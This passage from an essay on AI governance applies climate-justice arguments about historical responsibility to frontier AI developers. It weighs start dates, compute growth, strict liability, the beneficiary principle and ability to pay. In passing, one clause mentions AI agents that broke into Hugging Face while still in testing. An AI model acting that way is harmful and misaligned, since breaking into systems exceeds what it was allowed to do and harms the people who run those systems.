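| Middle of 2017 | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| June 2023 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| January 2025 | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| August 2025 | 27% | 14% | 10% |
| July 2026 | 63% | 50% | 45% |

Counting from 1990 excuses 60% of American emissions since 1850. By comparison, moving the start date for AI from 2015 to 2023 would excuse less than 4% of total compute, even at the slowest rate in the table. The start date matters for compute only if it is very recent.

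The fivefold figure describes models at the frontier, but the formula requires the growth of all the computing that developers use for training. OpenAI's total stock of computing grew by a factor of about 17 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. The share used to serve customers rose from less than half in 2024 to about half in 2025, so the computing used for research and training must have grown more slowly than the total. The world's stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the table includes that rate as a cautious lower figure.

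The growth rate is somewhat uncertain in both directions. Epoch AI found growth of about fourfold a year for notable models between 2010 and 2022, and recommends four- to fivefold to summarize the recent trend, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Growth may also slow. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which making them longer would not be worthwhile. But slower growth after 2026 would not make the 2023 date more important, because every later run adds to the part of the total that counts.

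Growth this fast also removes most of the difference between charging for the past and charging for the present. At fivefold annual growth, 80% of all training compute used up to the end of 2026 was used in 2026. Mittiga prefers to charge carbon emitters only for current emissions, partly to avoid arguments about history. An annual levy on training compute would avoid the same arguments about AI and give nearly the same shares as a full historical count. A government could then leave the dispute about 2015 and 2023 unsettled, but the early years would have almost no weight.

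### Three developers

Three hypothetical developers all do frontier work until the end of 2026. A starts in January 2016, B in January 2021 and C in July 2023, so they work for 11, 6 and 3.5 years. The table shows each developer's share of responsibility under different rules.

| What counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work since 2015 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Years of work since July 2023 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
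| Training compute since 2015 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Training compute since July 2023 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The compute rows assume that the three developers use equal amounts of compute now and that their use has grown at the same rate. The later date cuts A's share from over half to a third and almost doubles C's when responsibility is counted in years, but it barely changes the shares when responsibility is counted in compute. Counting models would give the same shares as counting years if each developer released one frontier model a year.

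The starting dates are close to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so data on those firms can be used to check the assumption of equal use. Epoch AI's middle estimates of their computing capacity at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for xAI, or 49%, 34% and 17% of the total. These shares are similar to those for years of work since 2015, but OpenAI's is largest here because it uses the most computing now, so a later start date would hardly reduce it.

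Estimates of current use are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. If the two firms divided a bill between them, Anthropic would owe 42% of it based on capacity and 29% based on spending. That gap is far larger than any effect of moving the date from 2015 to 2023, so negotiators who chose compute as the measure would do better to focus on audits than on the date.

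Each entrant's share of the bill also depends on the exponent that an index gives to responsibility. With the exponent of 0.4 that Baer and colleagues used for climate, and equal ability to pay, the shares by years since 2015 would be about 41%, 32% and 26%. The long head start still raises A's share, but by much less than in the first row.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

A cut-off treats June 2023 as fully excused and July 2023 as fully counted, although developers learned very little in between. Negotiators could reduce this jump by giving early years a lower weight. If a year between 2015 and the middle of 2023 counts a quarter as much as a later one, A has 7.5 × 0.25 + 3.5 = 5.4 weighted years, B has 4.1 and C has 3.5. Their shares are 41%, 32% and 27%.

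The weight of 0.25 is only an illustration, and it leaves a smaller jump at the same date. A weight that rose steadily from zero at the start of 2015 to one in the middle of 2023 would remove the jump and give 46%, 33% and 21%. It would also fit the evidence better, because reasons to suspect a serious risk accumulated gradually.

I think the weights are defensible as a compromise over uncertain evidence, like settling a lawsuit that neither side is sure of winning, even though some will object that a developer either could have been expected to know or couldn't, so a partial charge must be wrong in every case. The weights work less well for a developer whose founder had described the danger in public, since it can't claim partial ignorance. They barely change a count of compute, because a weight of one quarter reduces 0.3% to 0.075%.

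Weights could depend on conduct as well as time. In Christoph's permit scheme, independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same compute. A responsibility index weighted this way would answer the complaint that adding up years or operations treats careful and careless developers alike. But hardly anyone did such evaluations in 2016, so the weighting would work only for recent years.

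### Trained before, sold after

A start date also needs a rule for models that were already in use, such as GPT-4 if the date is in May 2023. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and was released on 14 March 2023, eleven weeks before the extinction statement (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). OpenAI kept selling it after the statement, and the list of versions in *GPT-4* includes updates of 13 June and 6 November 2023.

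GPT-4 falls in the excused period whether one goes by the end of its training or by its release. That seems too generous, because notice matters for what a party does after receiving it. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model in June 2023 or limited its uses, but it chose each month to keep selling it. A fair rule would give developers some months to test their existing models, and then count the original training of any model they still offered. The EU's rules allow a similar delay for models already on the market.

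A model that a developer trains before the date and first releases afterwards should count without any such delay, because the developer had notice before exposing the public to it. But a scheme that counted only released models would miss some of the risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

A developer that published open weights before the date can't withdraw the copies, so it has no later decision to answer for. The rule would therefore excuse some of the least reversible releases while charging companies for models they could switch off. That is right if the purpose is to assign blame, but it is harder to defend in a scheme for sharing costs.

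How much the boundary rule matters depends on the measure. Including one training run from 2022 would barely change OpenAI's share of compute. But in a count of frontier models, GPT-4 might be one of only a handful, so including it could change OpenAI's share noticeably.

### Arriving late

C has been on notice from its first day and can't claim any excused period. On a count of years since July 2023, it owes the same as A, which had seven and a half years to recruit researchers, win customers and build a reputation before anything counted. C could fairly say that the date lets A keep its lead for nothing. (Whether A should pay for gains that it made in excusable ignorance is a separate question.)

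C chose to enter when the warnings were already public, as A might point out. But A made a similar choice when it continued after the date, and starting earlier gave it no special permission to do so.

Late entrants also inherit the Transformer and other published methods without paying for the years of failed experiments that preceded them, and they can buy cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023, which would be a fourfold improvement in three and a half years. xAI, founded in 2023, trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, so a late entrant with enough money could evidently still get computing power. Catching up on customers may be harder, and xAI's decision to rent a large data centre to a competitor is at least consistent with that.

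A company in a poorer country can also cite the compliance burdens that the World Internet Conference report describes. The report proposes hearings at which more countries would be represented. An index can address part of the problem by taking ability to pay into account, so that a poor entrant would owe less whatever the start date. This doesn't require exempting every late entrant, and a firm as well funded as xAI has no claim to the same relief.

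Exempting small developers would be another way to help latecomers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. But *The California Report* warns that small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A limit based on company size could therefore excuse a late entrant that had read every warning and was adding as much to the danger as a much larger rival.

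## Deciding who carries the excused part

A start date determines whose conduct counts, but somebody still has to bear the cost of what came before it. *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice* (García-Portela, 2022) reports that 48.6% of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 came before 1990. For frontier AI, the size of the excused part depends on what a scheme counts. If developers divide a fund of $1 billion a year by training compute, a start date in the middle of 2023 excuses $3 million to $37 million of it, depending on how fast compute has grown. If they divide it by years of work, the same date excuses about $490 million for the three imaginary developers compared earlier.

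When an index divides the whole cost in proportion to recent contributions, recent contributors pay for the excused part too. Negotiators could instead charge them only for what they caused, but Kingston points out that the rest of the climate burden would fall on the victims, who are mostly poor people in the tropics. With AI, the rest might fall on the hospitals that hackers attack, or on the taxpayers who pay to protect them.

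Anyone who rejects both results has to find someone else to carry the excused part. The main candidates are early contributors despite their ignorance, people who benefited from the early work, contributors who would have done the same if they had known about the risk, and whoever is most able to carry it.

### Charging early contributors anyway

Strict liability makes people pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care and could not have known. *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, by the economist Eric Neumayer (2000), argued for counting the whole record of emissions. The philosopher Henry Shue had taken a similar view a year earlier, and *Climate Change Burden Sharing* (McLaughlin, 2019) quotes his remark that parents everywhere "teach their children to clean up their own mess". A child who spills a drink by accident usually has to wipe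 it up, and nobody thinks of this as a punishment.

Neumayer also argues that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere, wherever and whenever they live, so countries that used more than their share owe something to the rest. Ignorance seems to matter less to this argument, because someone who eats two people's dinners by mistake has still left another person without one.

Kingston collects several objections to strict liability for early emissions. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf notes that it usually applies only to people who learned in advance that they would have to pay for any bad effects, and nobody told early emitters that. Derek Bell adds that environmental law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous or unusual activities, whereas almost everyone burned coal. Kingston doubts that the rule has any moral basis. Legislators may have adopted it mainly because fault is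 hard to prove, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it sacrificed an important principle to secure more obedience and convictions.

The objection from common use fails for frontier AI because only a handful of firms can afford the largest training runs. American courts treat blasting with explosives as an unusual activity even though many people handle chemicals. Similarly, if a developer pointed out that universities all over the world were training neural networks in 2014, that would not show that frontier training is common.

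The objection that nobody told developers they would have to pay is harder to dismiss. Sam Altman's 2015 essay warned of danger but gave developers no reason to expect liability. Someone who calls a technology a threat to human existence and then founds a company to build it can hardly be surprised at having to pay, but that person was not ignorant and so has no excused period. Strict liability makes a difference only for a developer with a real excuse. A developer that read the warnings in 2012, consulted leading researchers, reasonably concluded that the danger was remote and took ordinary care would have such an excuse, and could not have expected to pay.

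García-Portela thinks most people who excuse early emitters object to strict liability only when it is applied to conduct that is already over. They accept a law that makes chemical companies pay for accidental pollution however careful they were, because a company that knows the rule can decide whether to take the risk. Legislators have sometimes imposed retrospective liability anyway. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste, and courts have applied it to waste that companies dumped legally before it passed. A retrospective charge on early AI developers would therefore have a precedent, but the precedent doesn't answer the complaint that such charges are unfair.

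A rule that lawmakers announce in advance avoids this complaint. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it does. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any developer to pay for or any insurer to cover, he also proposed extra damages in cases where a system does limited harm but could easily have done far worse.

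Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller failure that its developer can pay for. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer account for it in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller failure, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so this would be a considerable change.

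Weil's proposal would do little about the excused part, because it is meant to change what developers do next. It might cover an old model that a company still sells, since the company can withdraw it. It would not make anyone pay for research in 2014 that hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. American law on abnormally dangerous activities also covers only foreseeable risks, and the EU's product liability directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Both are therefore less strict than the principle Neumayer and Shue defended.

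The objection about the moral basis of strict liability is only partly right. Hart was writing about criminal punishment, and convicting a blameless person is much worse than making them pay. But a charge that legislators impose now can't change how careful developers were in 2014, so there must be some other reason for early developers to owe the money. The most promising reason is that they put other people at risk and kept the profits. If that is the reason, the charge should depend on who has the profits.

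### Following the benefits

Under the beneficiary principle, people who have gained from the activity behind a problem should help pay for it. Its defenders think it avoids the objection from ignorance, because the duty comes from what people now have, not from what anyone knew. Similarly, someone who buys a stolen painting in good faith usually has to give it back.

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, discusses what he calls modified strict liability, under which ignorant polluters pay if they have benefited from the pollution. In one of his examples, which Kingston also discusses, someone treads on a spot on the ground and unknowingly harms people on the other side of the world. If that person also gained from doing so, Caney thinks it is no longer unfair to ask them for some of the gain.

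Kingston has no firm intuition about the treader. He suspects that people who do may be assuming the treader is better off than the victims, in which case the duty comes from the treader's wealth rather than from the benefit. He also describes people who benefit from something that hurts someone else but don't seem to owe compensation. Beth marries Adam and breaks Henry's heart, and Ben starts a business that ruins Henriette's. Similarly, if an earthquake exposes a vein of gold in a landowner's field, somebody should help the earthquake's victims, but it need not be the landowner.

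I find these cases less convincing for AI. Most people accept that rivals in love and business may hurt one another, but not that a company may endanger the lives of strangers. Kingston anticipates a similar reply, based on consent, and answers that Ben would owe little even to a naive teenager who hadn't understood the risks of going into business. That may be so, but only because taking someone's customers is usually permissible, whereas endangering people's lives usually isn't.

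His better answer to the comparison with stolen goods is that the buyer of a stolen painting knows it is valuable and is wrong only about who owns it, whereas early emitters didn't know they were using anything up. Even in 1950, fossil fuels accounted for less than 1% of all the carbon entering the atmosphere, most of which came from natural sources. AI has no clear equivalent of the stolen painting. Writers whose books developers used as training data may have a claim, but it would be for the copying, not the risk.

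García-Portela argues that shifting the bill from polluters to beneficiaries is unjustified, even if one sympathises with the victims. She asks why ignorance should excuse anyone from paying. A plausible answer is that people plan their lives around the resources they expect to have, so a bill they could not have foreseen is unfair. That answer would also excuse the beneficiaries, because people in industrialised countries have relied for generations on wealth from burning fossil fuels and had no more reason to expect this bill than the emitters did.

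She acknowledges that her argument is conditional, because ignorance might excuse people for some other reason. One could also object that the victims' needs matter more than anyone's plans. She replies that this would justify charging ignorant polluters too, so it gives no reason to prefer the beneficiary principle.

This argument is weaker for AI than for climate, because its force depends on how long people relied on the benefits before they learned about the harm. Nobody has planned a life around the profits of frontier AI the way whole countries have planned around roads and power stations. OpenAI's first backers had about seven and a half years between the company's launch and the extinction statement, and most of the company's commercial success came after ChatGPT appeared near the end of that period.

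Another of her objections applies fairly well to AI. The beneficiary principle links a benefit to a harm from the same source, so money earned from emissions should pay only for damage that emissions cause. Someone then has to separate the floods that climate change caused from those that would have happened anyway. A fund to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hacking would face a similar problem, because better security also keeps out hackers who don't use AI.

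The benefits would also be hard to trace. An early investor who sold shares in 2024 took part of the gain, and the buyer may have paid full price for what remained. Late entrants built on the Transformer without paying for it. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that grew out of the early research, and charging them would be impractical and probably unfair. A workable version would have to focus on the gains of early developers and their first investors.

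The principle still has defenders. Duus-Otterström (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, uses it to challenge Axel Gosseries's claim that emissions before 1990 are morally unimportant for present duties.

### Would knowing have made a difference?

Butt grants, for the sake of argument, that early emitters were excusably ignorant and not to blame. He doesn't think their ignorance exempts them from the cost if they would have emitted just as much knowing the likely consequences. He calls this the counterfactual condition. It concerns remedial responsibility, so someone can meet the condition without deserving punishment.

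Butt considers two challenges. The epistemic challenge is that nobody can know what people would have done with information they never had. Butt replies that certainty is too much to ask and suggests requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. He thinks early emitters meet the condition even by that standard. For much of the period, the industrial powers were conquering and exploiting other countries, so it is hard to imagine them leaving coal in the ground for the sake of those countries' descendants. Emissions also kept rising after the science was clear. Caney reports that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.1% a year in the 1990s and by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004.

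Butt admits that neither piece of evidence may be enough on its own. People who carry on after learning that something is harmful might never have started if they had known from the beginning. He also mentions a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments acted quickly once scientists showed that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

The normative challenge is that what people would have done shouldn't matter. Courts don't punish people for crimes they would have committed given the chance. Caney accepts that emitters would probably have carried on emitting, but objects that they did not in fact act wrongly, and that treating them as if they had would violate a fair procedure.

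Butt agrees about punishment. But somebody has to bear the loss when harm is done, and he thinks the person who caused it needs a good reason to pass that loss to others. He borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a man comes home and switches on his hall light. Through an extraordinary series of coincidences, this causes a flash of electricity that burns his neighbour. The man can honestly say that he would never have touched the switch if he had known, and Butt calls him innocent "all the way down".

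Butt compares this with a company that makes a pesticide from either of two substances, X and Y, using whichever is easier to buy. The company learns that X makes people ill but carries on using both. Y later turns out to be just as harmful, although careful tests had found nothing wrong with it. The company was excusably ignorant about Y, but it can't say that it would have stopped using Y if it had known, because it kept using X after learning of the harm. Butt thinks it should pay for the harm from Y as well.

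I think Butt is right about the company, but the case is unusually clear because the company was knowingly poisoning people with X while selling Y. An AI counterpart would be a laboratory that sold one model after tests showed it was dangerous, alongside another that it had good reason to think harmless. A laboratory's conduct in 2024 is weaker evidence of what it would have done in 2014.

None of the three best-known laboratories announced a pause after the open letter of March 2023, and all of them kept developing more capable models after their heads signed the extinction statement. This is some evidence of how they would have responded earlier, and it seems unlikely that a better argument in 2016 would have persuaded them to close.

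But by 2023 they had investors, thousands of employees and powerful competitors, and stopping would have meant giving up far more than in 2013. A few people did change course when they came to take the danger seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it. The number of people involved also matters. Butt can treat industrial emissions as the result of millions of decisions, so a few changes of mind would have made no visible difference. But early frontier AI depended on a few laboratories, so one founder's change of mind might have mattered a great deal.

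It also matters which conduct the scheme charges for. Developers took part in new safety testing after 2023, so earlier knowledge might have led them to do more safety testing and research without using much less computing. A developer could then meet Butt's condition for training its models but not for neglecting precautions.

Founders who described the danger before they started are better evidence than the events of 2023. Altman and the founders of Anthropic began new companies with the warnings in mind, which answers the worry that people who continue might never have begun had they known the danger. Butt's argument isn't needed for them, because they were not ignorant. They show that people could know the danger and still build, but they are a biased sample, because researchers who read the same warnings and decided to stay out of the field founded no laboratories.

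This evidence makes it likely that some early developers would have carried on, but it doesn't establish that beyond reasonable doubt for early developers in general. Butt allows for a more modest use of his condition, in which meeting it only weakens the excuse. That would fit the evidence on AI better. It would also give developers a good incentive, because a firm that responds well to a new warning today makes it more believable that its earlier mistakes were innocent.

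### Those who can afford it

Caney's answer, which he confirmed in *Justice and the duties of the advantaged* (2011), combines two principles: polluters pay for the problems they cause, and people who are able to pay cover at least some of what polluters can't. Kingston reports that Caney uses ability to pay for the burden from emitters who no longer exist. Under Caney's modified strict liability, surviving emitters who were ignorant might have to pay out of their benefits. Kingston prefers a cleaner division, in which recent contributions determine shares of the recent burden and ability to pay can cover everything older. His main conclusion is that none of the usual arguments justifies sharing the older burden according to who emitted what.

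Ability to pay has practical advantages as a principle. Caney points out that nobody has to reconstruct the past to decide who should pay for a sea wall, although preventing further harm still requires knowing what causes it. The principle also avoids sending a large bill to a country that polluted heavily and is now poor. The usual objection is that it appeals only to people who already believe rich countries have strong duties to poor ones. That objection has less force for AI, because a government can pay for safety testing or hospital security at home through ordinary taxes.

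McLaughlin thinks that wealth can also serve as a proxy for historical responsibility, since countries that burned more fossil fuel generally became richer. Wealth is a much worse proxy in the case of AI, because many of the richest companies and countries made their money long before anyone trained a large language model.

A bank or a drug company might therefore ask why it should pay for a danger that others created. If the early developers were innocent, their share of the cost resembles the damage from a natural disaster, and most people accept paying taxes for disaster relief. Either company would have a much stronger complaint about paying for what developers did after the start date.

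### Contributors who have vanished

Kingston roughly calculates that people now dead produced about half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750. Some states that emitted early have also disappeared, and citizens of those that survive can ask why they should pay for what their great-grandparents did. Strict liability doesn't answer that question, and neither does proof that their great-grandparents would have kept emitting even if they had known about the harm.

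With frontier AI, there is usually still someone to hold responsible. Google, OpenAI and Meta still exist, and some of the people who led the early work still run the laboratories. When one firm buys another, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a scheme can assign the acquired firm's share to the buyer. Some small laboratories have closed, but measured by training compute, they would add almost nothing to the total.

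The more serious problem is a developer that still exists but can't pay. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student, proposed a way to handle this in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025). He cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. A firm that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to guard against anything worse than bankruptcy. Friedman would therefore make the other frontier firms cover the damages that the responsible firm can't, as American insurers do through state guaranty associations when one of them fails.

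Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which regulators might estimate from its compute and AI revenue. If a disaster cost $500 billion and the responsible firm could pay $200 billion, the other firms would owe the remaining $300 billion, and a firm with half of their total risk would owe $150 billion. Friedman hopes this would lead competitors to watch one another and share safety methods. The scheme could be combined with almost any rule about who is liable in the first place, including Weil's.

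The proposal deals well with a bankrupt contributor, but it has limits when applied to the excused part. Because the shares depend on present risk, a late entrant might pay for damage from a system that a competitor built before the entrant existed. Firms can also monitor only what their competitors let them see. And a disaster as costly as the pandemic could bankrupt the whole industry, leaving governments to pay after all.

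I think ability to pay is the best of these answers for the part of the cost that comes from truly ignorant conduct. That part is too small, when measured by compute, to justify a long argument about hidden motives and old profits. But if we measure it by years, it is large enough for the early developers' gains to matter, and under a fair scheme they could contribute some of those gains before taxpayers had to pay. Most of the answers give the same result for a firm like Google, which started early, has profited and can easily pay. They differ most over early laboratories that failed, wealthy latecomers, and rich companies that stayed out of AI.

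| Answer | Who pays for climate change | Who pays for frontier AI | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the whole cost by recent contributions | Recent emitters, including newly industrialised countries | Every developer active after the start date | Late entrants pay for more than they caused |
| Leave the cost where it falls | Mostly poor people in the tropics | Victims and those who protect them | They did not create the risk |
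| Strict liability | Early emitters or their successors | Early developers and firms that bought them | Nobody told them they would have to pay |
| Beneficiary principle | People and countries that industrialisation made rich | Early developers and investors, out of their gains | Tracing the gains |
| Butt's counterfactual condition | Countries whose emitters would have carried on anyway | Early developers that would have built anyway | Weak evidence about what they would have done |
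| Ability to pay, for the excused part only | Rich countries and people | Taxpayers and wealthy firms | Some of them had nothing to do with AI |
| Shared residual liability | Not proposed | Surviving frontier firms, according to present risk | It applies only after a disaster, and the firms may run out of money |
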